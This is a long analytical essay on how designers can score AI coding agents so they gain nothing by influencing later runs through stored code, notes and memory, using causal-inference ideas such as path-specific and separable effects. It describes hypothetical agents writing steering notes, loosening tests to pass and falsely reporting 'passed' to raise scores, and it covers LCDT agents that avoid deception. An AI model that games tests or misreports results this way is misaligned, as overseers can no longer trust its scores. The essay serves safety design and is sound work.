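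The training procedure repeats each sequence eight times and reinforces a rewrite to the extent that its return exceeds the average of the eight. If a designer cut the link to later tasks, the comparison would no longer include the document's effect on those tasks, and no rewrite could gain an advantage by being more helpful. Setting the discount to zero would have the same effect, because every return would be zero. The experimenters tried discounts between 0.3 and 0.7, and the final results differed by no more than about one percentage point. But with no credit from later tasks, the model could not have learned from them which documents help.

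Forecasting raises the same problem without any stored files. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a model that cares only about results people can verify soon after it answers. It may be hard to get useful work from such a model on a question that resolves years later, because the evidence needed to reward a good forecast arrives after the period the model cares about. This difficulty would come from the model's own short-term motives, even if nobody had cut anything on purpose.

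### Cutting the objective or resetting the state

A designer worried about cross-run influence could also delete the stored state between runs. This *reset* leaves later runs with nothing to read. A cut changes only the score, so later runs still read the repository, but the agent no longer has a motive to improve it for them.

In the four-option example, an agent facing a reset would make the same choice as under the later-run cut. Suppose the user receives the fixed program before the repository goes back to its old state. The refactor's later gain then really is 0, the options are worth 0, 3, 1 and 2.5, and the agent makes the quick patch. Under the cut, however, later runs still gain 6 if anyone does the refactor for some other reason, while a reset makes that gain impossible. For the same reason, it would be misleading to measure task loss only against the options that survive a reset.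 The quick patch would then be the best available action and the loss would be zero, although the designer has still given up 4 points of value.

A reset also deletes any misleading note that a run leaves by mistake, while a cut does nothing about it. Context swapping also changes the environment instead of the score, but it leaves the altered state in place for another learner.

Lu and colleagues tested something close to a reset when they removed the skill document but kept the three-task sequences. By the end of training on the household tasks, this version's reward was about three percentage points lower than the full method's. That difference doesn't measure the loss from a cut, because after a cut the model would still have written documents, but without any training in how to make them useful.

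Results from another system, *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), allow a rough comparison of the two. One model solves tasks and never changes, and a second, the curator, adds, edits and deletes files in a repository of skills. The curator's main reward depends on the average success of the tasks that come after its first edit, and a later-run cut removes that dependence. With the same small open model in both roles, the success rates on the household tasks were as follows.

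| Arrangement | Success rate | What it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stored skills | 47.9% | A reset |
| Repository kept by an untrained curator | 53.1% | A cut |
| Repository kept by the trained curator | 61.2% | Full credit for later results |

On these figures, about two-fifths of the benefit of stored skills remained when the curator was not rewarded for producing it, because a language model can already write passable notes. The comparison could overstate or understate the loss from a cut. The trained curator was also rewarded for valid edits, concision and content that another model judged to be good, so the reward for later success may not account for the whole 8-point difference. However, the untrained curator had not been trained with any penalty for writing. An agent trained under a cut that penalized effort would learn to write less, and might lose some of the benefit that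 the untrained curator provided.

Giving a curator credit for later success has the opposite drawback, because it would reward any note that raises later scores, whether the note teaches later runs something or helps them exploit a weak test. A designer who uses this kind of credit accepts the incentive that a cut is supposed to remove.

### An agent with no reason to ask for help

The same loss appeared in an earlier proposal with a different purpose. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) wanted to prevent AI systems from deceiving people. They lacked a definition of deception precise enough to forbid it, so they looked for something broader to rule out. Under ordinary causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, applies the same rule after deleting the last link on every path in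 the causal model from the agent's decision to another decision. The other decisions may belong to people, other AI systems or the agent's future self.

Each disconnected decision still needs a value in the model. As a baseline, LCDT gives it the distribution that would follow from a fixed prior belief about what the agent will do. The agent can learn from experience that its actions affect other people, and it makes the deletions only when it makes a choice.

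Two of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems differ only in how the agent's answer leads to the reward. In both, the agent has to give one of two answers, one of which is wanted. In the first, the reward depends on a direct comparison with the wanted answer, and the LCDT agent answers correctly. In the second, the reward depends on whether a person who sees the answer approves it. The agent is then indifferent between the answers, even if it knows which is right, because in its model nothing it tells the person will change what the person does. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that such an agent could not even ask somebody to open a door for it.

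Holtman, commenting on the proposal, extended the point to agents that act over many steps. If a person in the environment supplies the reward, all behaviours seem equally good to the agent, and it becomes useless for economic purposes. An agent rewarded by a sensor may perform very well and have less incentive to deceive the people around it. Similarly, in the coding example, an LCDT agent graded by automatic tests would count the test score, ignore the later runs and make the quick patch. If a human reviewer replaced the tests, it would count only the drawbacks of acting and do nothing.

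Loosening the cut restores the unwanted behaviour along with the useful behaviour. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant that lets an effect pass through one other decision before deleting the link. This agent would have a reason to ask for the door to be opened. But in another of their problems, the agent earns points for matching a person's choice in each round, and can earn more in total by failing every early round so that the last person copies it. LCDT matches the person each time, while the looser variant deliberately fails the early rounds.

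Joe Collman raised a more serious objection in the discussion of the proposal. An LCDT agent ignores the harm it could do through other decisions as well as the good. It might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. The repository cut has the same weakness. If the coding example had a fifth option, deleting the repository to save 0.1 in storage costs, the score would still be calculated as if the repository were intact. Deletion would score 0.1, and the agent would choose it over doing nothing. If the repository was worth 20 to its owners, the task loss would rise from 7 to almost 27.

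Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not necessarily one with good aims. If the agent is going to delete itself, it has no reason to hide this, so it will do so during training, where its designers can see the problem and correct it. Collman accepted that this would prevent deception, but he doubted that designers could find an agent that behaved well in the first place, since an LCDT agent with almost any goal would accept unlimited damage on the paths it ignores for a tiny gain on the paths it counts.

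Shimi and Hubinger defend LCDT's usefulness mainly by proposing that the agent simulate other agents, a job that does not require it to influence anybody. The agent's reward would depend on how closely its output matches what some other system would produce, such as an idealised person who can consult many copies of themselves. The simulated system may plan far ahead and care about its effects on people, but the simulator only has to predict what that system would do next, and it has no reason to manipulate anyone to make the prediction easier. In terms of the three layouts, the useful work now bypasses the cut.

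Collman questioned whether this would work in practice, because an accurate simulation of a person may contain parts that themselves count as decision-makers. The agent would then ignore its own influence on those parts and misjudge any adjustment it made to the simulation. Hubinger agreed this was a concern. He thought simulating an agent without creating one internally might be safer, but might also be impossible to do efficiently.

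The defence has another limit when applied to stored state. A simulator's answer can be correct whether or not anybody acts on it, but most of the sound refactor's benefit comes from later runs reading the new code and working differently because of it. A score that ignores that response leaves out 6 of the refactor's 10 points of benefit.

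## Scoring one stored item along one path but not another

The later-run cut keeps the reward for passing tests by using two versions of the repository in one calculation. The designer runs the tests on the repository with the agent's commit, but works out the later run's result as if that run had opened the repository without the commit. Write R(*a*) for the repository after action *a*, and R(ā) for the repository after the default action, which sets the baseline. If T is the test result and L is the later run's result, the score is

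U(T(R(*a*)), L(R(ā))).

In practice, the later run opens the same repository that the tests ran on. However many runs are logged, each will have both results with the commit or both without it, never one with and one without. Whether a designer needs such mixed pairs depends on how the reward combines the two results.

### The recanting witness

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when experiments can determine an effect that travels along some causal paths but not others. The obstacle is a *recanting witness*, a variable that lies on a counted path from the action to the outcome and also has a cut path leading from it to the outcome. Like a witness who changes their story, the variable has to take its value under one action along the counted path and its value under another action along the cut path. The repository is a recanting witness under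 the later-run cut, since it affects the reward through the tests, which count, and through the later run, which does not.

Their theorem has two halves. If the diagram contains a recanting witness, experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect, even if the experimenter can set any of the variables to any value and measure the rest. If it contains no recanting witness, experiments can determine the effect, provided that no hidden factor influences more than one variable. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the condition with a stray "no" that reverses it, but they apply it correctly.)

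The paper's example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so the calculation needs the value of pneumonia with AZT along one path and its value without AZT along the other, and no experiment can supply that combination. The researcher can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. It is enough to cut the link from AZT to headaches, so no variable needs two values.

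Avin and colleagues show that whenever experiments can determine a path-specific effect, one can move all of its cuts back to the arrows that leave the action. The repository cut is already at one of those arrows, so a designer can evaluate it by experiment, but it removed all reward for work in the coding example. Experiments can't, in general, evaluate the later-run cut, which keeps the test score.

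Dividing the world into a delicate and a robust part does not avoid this problem if the agent acts over many steps. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the robust state after the first action has a direct effect on later rewards, which is counted, and an effect on the later delicate state, which is ignored. This makes the robust state a recanting witness, so beyond a single step their method needs a simulator or further assumptions.

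To prove the theorem, Avin and colleagues construct two models in which a variable is 0 or 1, depending on the action and on a hidden factor with three equally likely values. In both models, the variable is 1 two-thirds of the time under the first action and one-third of the time under the second, so every experiment gives the same results. But switching from the first action to the second would turn a 0 into a 1 in a third of cases in one model and never in the other. Experiments can't detect this difference because each case can be observed under only one action.

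### When the reward is a sum

The theorem concerns the whole distribution of the outcome, and it allows the variables to depend on one another in any way. An agent that maximises expected reward needs only an average, which is sometimes much easier to obtain. Suppose the reward is the test score plus the later score. Then the expected score is

E[T(R(*a*))] + E[L(R(ā))].

The second term is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which action scores highest. The designer can drop it and score the run, including its costs, on what is visible when the run ends. This requires no default action, simulator or model of later runs. In the coding example, setting both later gains to zero under the later-run cut had the same effect.

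Medical statistics has an equivalent condition. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, review attempts to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable (a mediator). Researchers can determine the direct effect by assuming that the treatment changes the outcome by the same amount at every level of the mediator. They have to argue that the body works this way, but an agent's designer can make the condition true by writing the reward as a sum.

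### A bonus that depends on both results

Sometimes a sum doesn't express what the designer wants. Suppose a project reaches a milestone only if the tests pass and a later ticket (a request for a piece of work) is closed, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching it. Under the later-run cut, the designer gives the bonus if the tests pass with the commit and the later ticket would close without the commit. Even if experiments show that each happens 50 per cent of the time, the probability that both happen on the same occasion can be anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

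For example, suppose a package server installs an old or a new version of a library with equal probability, and the tests pass with the commit only if the version is new. If the ticket also closes without the commit only when the version is new, the agent earns the bonus half the time. If the ticket closes without the commit only when the version is old, the agent never earns it. In both cases, separate trials would show the tests passing half the time with the commit and the ticket closing half the time without it. Recording the version would distinguish the two cases, but in a real system some of the randomness usually goes unrecorded.

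The uncertainty can change which action is best. If the bonus is worth 10 points, its expected value is between 0 and 5, so a plainer commit that earns 3 points for certain might be better or worse. More trials of the same kind won't show which. Adding the scores avoids this problem too. With one point for the tests and one for the ticket, the expected total is 1 however the two results are related.

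If the two results have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability of both is at least the larger of 0 and *p* + *q* − 1, and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. The range narrows when either result is nearly certain. If the tests pass 95 per cent of the time and the other result has a probability of 50 per cent, the bonus probability must be between 45 and 50 per cent, which may be precise enough to choose an action.

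Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, derived similar limits for direct effects in medicine. These limits can be wide. In one simulation by Andrews and Didelez, a treatment's direct effect lowered the probability of a good outcome by about 5 percentage points, but the limits ranged from a 42-point fall to a 57-point rise.

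### Copying the store before the commit

Robins and Richardson describe a procedure that would settle the question in medicine. The researcher withholds the treatment, records the mediator, and returns the patient to their earlier condition, then gives the treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value and observes the outcome. This is rarely possible with a patient, and impossible if the patient dies during the first part of the trial.

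A repository is much easier to restore. Just before the agent commits its work, the designer copies the repository, along with the memory entries, installed packages and open tickets that a later run would read. If the default action is something other than doing nothing, the designer applies it to the copy. The agent then commits its work to the original, where the tests run. Later work runs on both versions. The later run in the original does the work the maintainers need, while the one in the copy supplies the ticket result for the score. The designer has a test result with the commit and a ticket result without it, both from the same starting point, and can see directly whether the agent earned the bonus. The designer can also compare the two later runs to estimate the influence that the score leaves out.

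Some things won't be the same in the copy:

- A maintainer who has reviewed the commit can't forget it before helping with the ticket in the copy.
- A live service may return different data an hour later. It may also act on both requests, so that a customer receives two refunds.
- Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and programs can depend on timing. Reusing the same random seed helps only to a point, because the two later runs begin to differ as soon as they read different files.

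An imperfect copy can still remove most of the uncertainty. Suppose half of the starting repositories are in good condition and half in bad. In a good one, the tests pass with the commit 90 per cent of the time, and the ticket closes without it 90 per cent of the time. In a bad one, both figures are 10 per cent. Each result has an overall probability of 50 per cent. But the probability that both happen must be between 80 and 90 per cent in a good repository and between 0 and 10 per cent in a bad one, so the overall bonus probability is between 40 and 50 per cent. If the remaining randomness in the two results is independent, it is 41 per cent. Copying accounts for the starting repository's effect on both results, so only the effect of things outside it remains uncertain.

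Running the later work takes most of the extra compute. A designer who judges each of 100 runs by 10 later runs on a fresh copy needs 1,000 extra runs. The estimate for a single commit is still rough. If the ticket closes half the time, the standard error from 10 attempts is about 16 percentage points.

Some training procedures make several attempts from the same starting point, and these attempts can share baseline runs to reduce the extra computation. Lu and colleagues, for example, made eight attempts at each sequence of tasks. The baseline does not depend on what the agent does, so one set of 10 later runs could serve all eight attempts, which cuts the extra computation to an eighth. If the reward is a sum, the designer needs none of these runs, because they would only measure a constant.

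### Why the copy has to be fresh

The copy used to judge a commit should lack only that commit. Making one copy at the start of a project and using it to judge every later commit would take even fewer resources, but by the hundredth commit that copy would lack all hundred. A ticket about a function added in the fortieth commit would fail in the copy, whatever the hundredth contained, so the score would reflect the absence of the whole project rather than of the hundredth commit alone.

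The copy will drift even if agents keep working in it, because each change affects what the next run reads and does. The same drift undermined context swapping in the recommendation simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out another fault in that method. It reuses its copies every few steps, so a learner can return to a copy it changed earlier. Context swapping therefore weakens but does not remove the incentive to influence later results.

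A designer can avoid both faults by making a new copy immediately before each action to be scored and never using a copy that contains that action's effects. The new copy will still include the work of earlier runs, along with any misleading notes they left. This is correct because the score measures only what the present action adds. Updating only some of an old copy's files is unsafe because it could combine files that never existed together.

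### Assumptions about two worlds at once

If copying takes too many resources or is too imperfect, the designer has to assume something about how results with the commit relate to results without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that simulations permit such assumptions. One option is to assume the two results are independent, so that the repository's outcome with the commit gives no information about its outcome without it. In the original bonus example, this assumption gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent.

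Robins and Richardson give an alternative called *rank preservation*, the assumption that cases keep the same order in both worlds. If the repositories that turn out best with the commit would also have turned out best without it, the bonus probability is 50 per cent. Both assumptions fit every possible observation, so Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to get an answer.

In a simulator, the programmer chooses how chance events in the two worlds are related. Using fresh random numbers for the second world makes its chance events independent, while reusing the old ones links the two worlds. Two simulators could match a company's records equally well and still give bonus probabilities of 25 and 50 per cent, so a computed figure may not be accurate for the real repository. Full independence seems a poor assumption for stored software, because a repository with one commit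 removed is nearly identical to the original. Independence is more reasonable for the random word choices in two separate later runs.

Statisticians disagree about such assumptions even when there is no recanting witness. Judea Pearl's causal models give each variable its own independent source of randomness. This implies that the value a person's mediator would take without treatment is independent of how they would respond to treatment with the mediator fixed at any given level. James Robins's models assume independence only within a single world. In the simplest case, with one treatment, one mediator and one outcome, Pearl's assumptions allow a researcher to calculate the direct effect exactly, while Robins's give only a range. Critics object that no experiment on those variables could prove Pearl's answer wrong. Robins and Richardson also report the reply that many ordinary causal claims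 depend on infeasible experiments or untestable assumptions.

Andrews and Didelez show how the extra assumption could fail, using an invented gene whose effects depend on whether a patient has knee replacement surgery. Without surgery, the gene damages the knee and slows walking. With surgery, it can't damage the artificial knee, but it causes scarring that lowers quality of life. The gene affects only one of the two measurements in each group, so it doesn't distort the relationship between them within either group. But it does link a patient's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with surgery, which is the pair the two-world calculation uses. When Andrews and Didelez simulated this case under many settings, the largest error for a yes-or-no measure of quality of life was about 4 percentage points. The true effect in that setting was only about 5 points, so the estimate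 missed most of it. A software fault could cause a similar problem if it broke the tests only when the commit was present and blocked the ticket only when the commit was absent.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces the two-world comparison with a question that a real experiment could answer, using a trial that separates the treatment into parts. For example, a nicotine-free cigarette would let researchers give smokers everything in tobacco except the nicotine. Under Pearl's assumptions, the two approaches are closely related except where there is a recanting witness.

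Chen and Lin (2025) defend the two-world definition in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*. They argue that a measure of the effect through a mediator should be zero if, for every person, either the treatment leaves the mediator unchanged or the mediator leaves the outcome unchanged. The two-world measure always meets this requirement, while the more testable alternatives meet it only under further assumptions that experiments cannot check. Researchers therefore have to choose between a measure that is easier to test and one that is certain to meet the requirement.

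Copying a store is close to the interventionist approach. It turns one repository into two, each with its own path to the score, and anyone can inspect both because they exist in the same world. The result matches the two-world score only to the extent that the copy reproduces everything relevant, but the designer can test some of the gaps, for example by running the same later work on two identical copies and checking how often the results differ.

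A wrong assumption about how the two worlds are related can make the agent choose a worse action, but it does not restore the incentive to influence later runs, since the action still cannot change the baseline. If the two results always occurred together, the 10-point bonus would be worth 5 points. A designer who assumed they were independent would value it at 2.5, so the agent would choose the plainer commit worth 3.

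## Splitting stored state into finer variables

So far the repository has been a single variable, so a designer working out the later run's result could only count or ignore everything in it together. This is why the later-run cut discarded the refactor's later benefit along with the steering note's. A *split* replaces the repository with several variables, such as its code and its notes. The designer can then hold the notes at their baseline and let the code change. Write C(*a*) for the code after action *a*, and N(ā) for the notes after the default action. Leaving out costs, the score becomes

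T(C(*a*)) + L(C(*a*), N(ā)),

where T is the test result and L is the later run's result. The later result counts again, but the agent can raise it only by changing the code.

The split also removes the recanting witness. Every path through the code counts, and the only cut is on the arrow from the action to the notes, so experiments can determine the score. This works only if the code does not affect the notes. If a tool generates documentation from the code, the code has one counted path and one cut path to the later run, so it becomes a recanting witness too.

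A repository is divided only into files, and a single file can serve several purposes, so the designer has to decide which divisions are useful.

### One value, several effects

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain why a broad variable can lack a single well-defined effect. In their invented example, researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. But total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Among people with a medium total, those with high HDL and low LDL have a 10 per cent chance of heart disease, while those with low HDL and high LDL have an 80 per cent chance.

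The example's figures imply a rate of about 48 per cent in the whole population. Setting a person's total cholesterol to medium could therefore greatly reduce their risk or greatly increase it, depending on how the doctor does it. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would give one figure for whichever diet or drug the experimenters used.

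"All tests pass" is a similarly coarse description of a repository. A run can make it true by repairing the program or by loosening a test, and the effect on later runs depends on which it did, just as the effect of medium total cholesterol on the heart depends on the types of cholesterol that make up the total.

A coarse variable can still be good enough for some outcomes. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that both routes to medium cholesterol give a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, though still not on another disease that depends on HDL alone. Similarly, "all tests pass" determines the present run's test score but not the later run's result. A designer therefore needs to divide a variable only until all the ways of setting it to a given value have the same effect on the scored outcomes.

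*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) applies this reasoning to school exams. One question in a New York algebra exam required students to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have, which could be hard for students still learning English. It is unclear what it would mean to change a student's status as an English learner and nothing else about the student. Suk and Lyu instead split that status into knowledge of English words and comprehension of lessons taught in English, because a school can act on each.

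### Nicotine and the rest of the cigarette

The statistical theory of such splits deals with *separable effects*, the effects of a treatment's components when an experimenter can set each one separately. Robins and Richardson introduced the idea, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* develops it with a trial in which some smokers quit. The researchers want to predict how many people would have heart attacks if they switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. Nobody in the trial got the other components of a cigarette without nicotine, because everyone got both or neither.

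The prediction is still possible under some assumptions. Nicotine must affect heart attacks only through high blood pressure, the other components must not affect blood pressure, and no hidden factor may influence both blood pressure and heart attacks. People on nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of people who quit, but otherwise the risks of smokers. Their heart attack rate would be

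Σ P(heart attack | smoker, *m*) × P(*m* | quitter),

where the sum covers both values of *m*, high blood pressure and normal blood pressure. To take invented figures, suppose that 40 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of quitters have high blood pressure, and that smokers have heart attacks at a rate of 10 per cent with it and 5 per cent without it. The rate is 7 per cent for ordinary smokers, and the formula predicts 6 per cent for people on nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes exist, a trial can check the prediction.

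Two accounts can name the same components but differ on how those components act. Suk and Lyu use the same cigarette example but reverse the routes, with nicotine acting on the heart directly and the other components acting through blood pressure. A designer who divides a repository into "code" and "notes" makes a similar causal claim about each part, which can be wrong.

The formula also requires every variable to respond directly to at most one of the components. A later run that reads both the code and the notes breaks this rule. Suppose later runs pass their tests 90 per cent of the time after a commit that changed both, and 40 per cent of the time without the commit. The whole 50-point gain might come from the code or from the notes. More logs of the same two kinds can't show which, so someone has to test the new code with the old notes.

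### Partial and full isolation

A split is useful for cutting only if each part acts by its own route. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Interpretation and Identification of Separable Effects in Competing Event Settings*, give exact conditions for this. They consider a blood-pressure treatment that may injure the kidneys and may also prevent deaths. Preventing deaths can itself increase the number of kidney injuries, because more people live long enough to have one. To distinguish the two routes, they split the treatment into a *kidney component*, which binds to receptors in the kidneys, and a *general component*, which is everything else. They then state two conditions:

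- Every causal path from the kidney component to death passes through kidney injury.
- Every causal path from the general component to kidney injury passes through death.

There is *full isolation* if both conditions hold, *partial isolation* if only one holds, and no isolation if neither does. Stensrud and colleagues think full isolation is unlikely here because the general component lowers blood pressure throughout the body, which can deprive the kidneys of blood and injure them directly. The kidney component may still meet its condition, which would leave partial isolation.

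In the case of stored state, a later run can do *sound work*, which means producing correct software, or engage in *gaming*, which means raising its score in some other way. The designer assigns the code to sound work and the notes to gaming. The code is isolated if every causal path from it to gaming passes through sound work, and the notes are isolated if every causal path from them to sound work passes through gaming.

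Partial isolation leaves some unwanted influence or some task loss, depending on which of the two conditions fails. A comment in the code that identifies a weak test breaks the code's condition. If the designer cuts only the notes, the agent still has an incentive to steer later runs by writing such comments. Build instructions in the notes break the notes' condition, and cutting the notes removes the agent's reward for writing those instructions.

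Even full isolation allows one path that a designer may want to block. A bug left in the code could make a later run's tests fail, and that run might loosen the tests in response. This path from the code to gaming passes through sound work, or the lack of it, so the code still counts as isolated. But the later run's inflated score would be part of the earlier agent's reward, so the diagram would still admit an incentive to affect gaming.

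Janvin, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference with Recurrent and Competing Events*, define a stricter condition, *strong partial isolation*, that rules this out. In their example, nursing-home patients in a trial either continue or stop taking both aspirin and blood-pressure drugs, and the researchers count faints. A blood-pressure drug might cause a faint that leads to a patient's death and so prevents any later faints. Under strong partial isolation, there is no causal path at all from the blood-pressure drug to death. For stored state, the equivalent is that changing the code does not affect gaming by any route. A designer who wants to remove all incentive to encourage gaming needs this condition for the part that stays in the score.

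Without isolation, an experiment that sets the components separately can still measure what each one does, but it cannot attribute each effect to a single route. Chen and Lin argue that when a treatment also changes a third factor affecting both the mediator and the outcome, splitting the treatment changes the original question and fails to capture the indirect effect. This objection matters less if a designer only wants to know how a later run would do with the new code and the old notes, but it matters again if the designer claims that run's score contains no reward for steering.

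González-Pérez, Wanis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Encoding and Inference on Separable Effects for Sustained Treatments* that researchers usually use their knowledge of the subject to accept or reject isolation. Their own definition of isolation, for treatments that people take repeatedly, ignores any path through a variable that the experiment holds fixed, such as whether patients keep taking the drug. Similarly, if a commit could encourage gaming only by changing which files the later run opens, a designer can block that path by fixing the list of files in advance.

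### What to cut in code, files and memory

The table below gives one plausible split for each kind of stored product, for a designer who wants later runs to benefit from the agent's work but does not want the agent to gain by directing how those runs pursue their scores.

| Product | Part | Keep or cut | Useful work that a cut would lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Program behaviour | Keep | Fixes, features and refactors |
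| Code | Tests | Keep new tests, cut changes to old ones | Corrections to faulty tests |
| Code | Comments | Cut | Explanations of difficult code |
| Code | Instruction files | Cut | Build steps and project conventions |
| Code | Configuration | Keep program settings, cut settings for tests and agents | Faster test runs and better tools |
| Files | Requested content | Keep | The product the user asked for |
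| Files | Metadata | Cut | Names and tags that make a file easy to find |
| Files | Extra files | Cut | Progress notes for resuming a task |
| Memory | Facts about the task | Keep | Details that later runs need, such as an agreed refund |
| Memory | Instructions to later runs | Cut | Reusable procedures |
| Memory | Records of past scores | Cut | Evidence about which methods worked |

Tests are hard to classify because later runs both benefit from them and are scored by them. Cutting all changes to tests would remove the agent's reason to loosen a test, but also its reason to add one that catches future bugs. If later code must still pass every old test, adding another can only make passing harder, so the designer can divide the tests again, keeping additions and cutting edits and deletions. The agent then loses credit for correcting an old test that was wrong. *An Interventionist Approach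 to Mediation Analysis* includes a similar second division, which splits the non-nicotine part of a cigarette into tar and everything else.

Comments are easier to separate mechanically because most programs run the same without them, although some tools read their settings from comments. Instruction files, which coding agents read before they start work, are an obvious place for an agent to steer a later run, but maintainers often want them. A designer could let people write these files and cut only the agent's changes to them. The designer would also need to sort configuration settings by who or what reads them. A setting that changes the program's time zone belongs with program behaviour, while one that makes the test system skip a folder belongs with the tests.

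Suppose a user asks an agent for a market report, which it saves as a file. The report is the requested content, and later runs may legitimately quote it or build on it. The file's name, date and tags affect which files later runs open first, so an agent could use them to promote its own work. Cutting them reduces task performance only a little if the user specifies where the report should go, but more in a large archive, where finding the file may depend on a well-chosen name. Extra files include the progress notes that let an agent in Ke's design continue with an empty context window. If a task is too long for one window, cutting those notes removes the reward for most of what makes finishing possible.

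Ding and colleagues note that older models of human thinking, such as Soar and ACT-R, stored facts and rules for action separately and handled them with different operations. In agents built on language models, nothing stops a lesson about procedure from overwriting a fact. Ding and colleagues propose labelling each stored item as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent can execute. A designer could then keep evidence and cut policies, provided the labels were right. But a stored preference can silently set a tool's defaults, so an entry phrased as a fact about the user may work as an instruction.

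Splitting helps little when the useful content is itself instructions. The skill document in SkillRise, for example, consists almost entirely of advice to later runs, so a designer would have to keep or cut nearly all of it.

### Building the mixed state

A *mixed state* combines some parts of the store as the agent's action left them with other parts as the default action would have left them. To build one, the designer sorts the agent's changes into code and notes and applies only the code changes to a fresh copy of the repository. A later run works on this copy, which has the new code and the old notes, and its result goes into the earlier agent's score.

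In the four-option example, the refactor's later gain of 6 comes from the code, and the unwanted gain of 8 comes from the steering note. With the notes at baseline and the code kept, doing nothing scores 0, the quick patch scores 3, and the refactor scores 4 + 6 − 3 = 7. The patch with a steering note scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, because the later run in the copy does not receive the note. Each score equals the option's intended value, since no wanted value passes through the notes. The agent chooses the refactor, and the task loss is 0.

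The loss returns if some of the wanted value depends on notes. Suppose the refactor alone brings a later gain of only 4, and a page explaining the new structure would take 0.5 in effort and raise that gain to 6. The refactor then has an intended value of 6.5 with the page and 5 without it. With the notes at baseline, the page adds no gain but still takes effort, so the refactor scores 4.5 with it and 5 without it. The agent leaves the page out, for a task loss of 1.5. The later-run cut would have led it to make the quick patch, for a loss of 3.5, so the split still avoids more than half of that loss.

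The old notes can also clash with the new code. If the refactor renames a function, a later run using the old notes will look for a name that no longer exists. The refactor then scores poorly because of a mismatch that the agent may have corrected in its own notes. In the original example, the refactor beats the quick patch as long as its measured later gain is above 2. If the mismatch reduces that gain from 6 to less than 2, the agent makes the patch and the task loss is 4. Automatically updating renamed functions in the old notes would prevent some of these clashes, although even a function's name can carry a hint to later runs.

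Mixed states take more computing than a baseline without the commit. Each mixed state contains one attempt's own code, so eight attempts need 80 later runs instead of sharing ten. These runs can no longer be skipped when the test and later scores are added together, because the later score now changes with the action.

Some parts of stored state, such as code and notes in different files, are easy to separate physically, like the two drugs in the nursing-home trial. Janvin and colleagues point out that the modified treatments need not be physical pieces of the original, as long as giving both has the same effects as giving the original. A designer could therefore ask another model to rewrite a mixed memory entry as two entries, one of facts and one of advice. But the two together might affect a later run differently from the original entry, so the designer would have to check whether they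 do.

### Testing a proposed split

A repository's designer can make every combination of its parts at once, whereas medical researchers often have to wait for somebody to produce a treatment without one of its components. If the parts are code and notes, and each can be old or new, there are four combinations. The designer gives each combination to many later runs and measures sound work and gaming separately. The following invented results would support splitting the stored state into code and notes.

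| Code | Notes | Later runs that pass by sound work | Later runs that pass by gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 40% | 0% |
| New | Old | 70% | 0% |
| Old | New | 40% | 20% |
| New | New | 70% | 20% |

These figures explain how the commit discussed earlier raised the pass rate from 40 to 90 per cent. The code added 30 points through sound work, and the notes added 20 through gaming. If the new code with the old notes had produced gaming in 10 per cent of runs, the code would have failed strong isolation. The designer would then search the code changes for comments or settings that belonged with the notes. If the new notes with the old code had raised sound work to 55 per cent, the notes would have contained useful information that the cut would leave unrewarded.

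Two more groups of runs can show whether the designer left anything out of the split. One group gets the agent's commit unchanged, and the other gets the untouched repository. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* explains that a complete treatment may behave differently from its two components put back together if the treatment contains something that belongs to neither. In a repository, that something might be a commit message, a file's date or a permission setting.

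The number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Three parts give eight combinations, and the five parts of code in the table above give 32. Changing one part at a time requires only six combinations, including the unchanged repository, but it misses effects that depend on two parts together. For example, a comment might recommend a setting that appears only in the new configuration file. With 100 runs per combination, a gaming rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so small effects would be hard to detect.

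Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. A new comment might make some later runs more likely to exploit a weak test and others less likely, leaving the overall rate of gaming unchanged. No experiment can fully exclude this, because each run happens either with the comment or without it. Repeating the comparison from many starting repositories would reveal some of these cases, for instance if the comment increased gaming in projects with weak tests and reduced it elsewhere.

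## Why a split can leak, and when it can be clean

A split is *incentive-clean* if the agent cannot raise its score through the part the designer cut. It is *information-clean* if later runs get only the information from the earlier run that their work requires.

A split can remove the agent's incentive to pass information through its notes and still let that information through. When a designer cuts the notes, the score uses the baseline notes, but the next run still reads the real ones. If the agent logs its guesses to help with its own debugging, the next run will read them and may act on them, even though the agent gained nothing from that. The cut does not prevent this, just as it did not stop preferences from drifting in Farquhar and colleagues' recommendation simulation.

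An information-clean split need not be incentive-clean either. For example, the later run might receive only one word from the earlier run, "passed" or "failed", which it needs to plan its work. If the earlier run's score includes the later run's result, the agent has an incentive to report whichever word raises that score, even if the word is false.

### Armstrong and Gorman's weapon example

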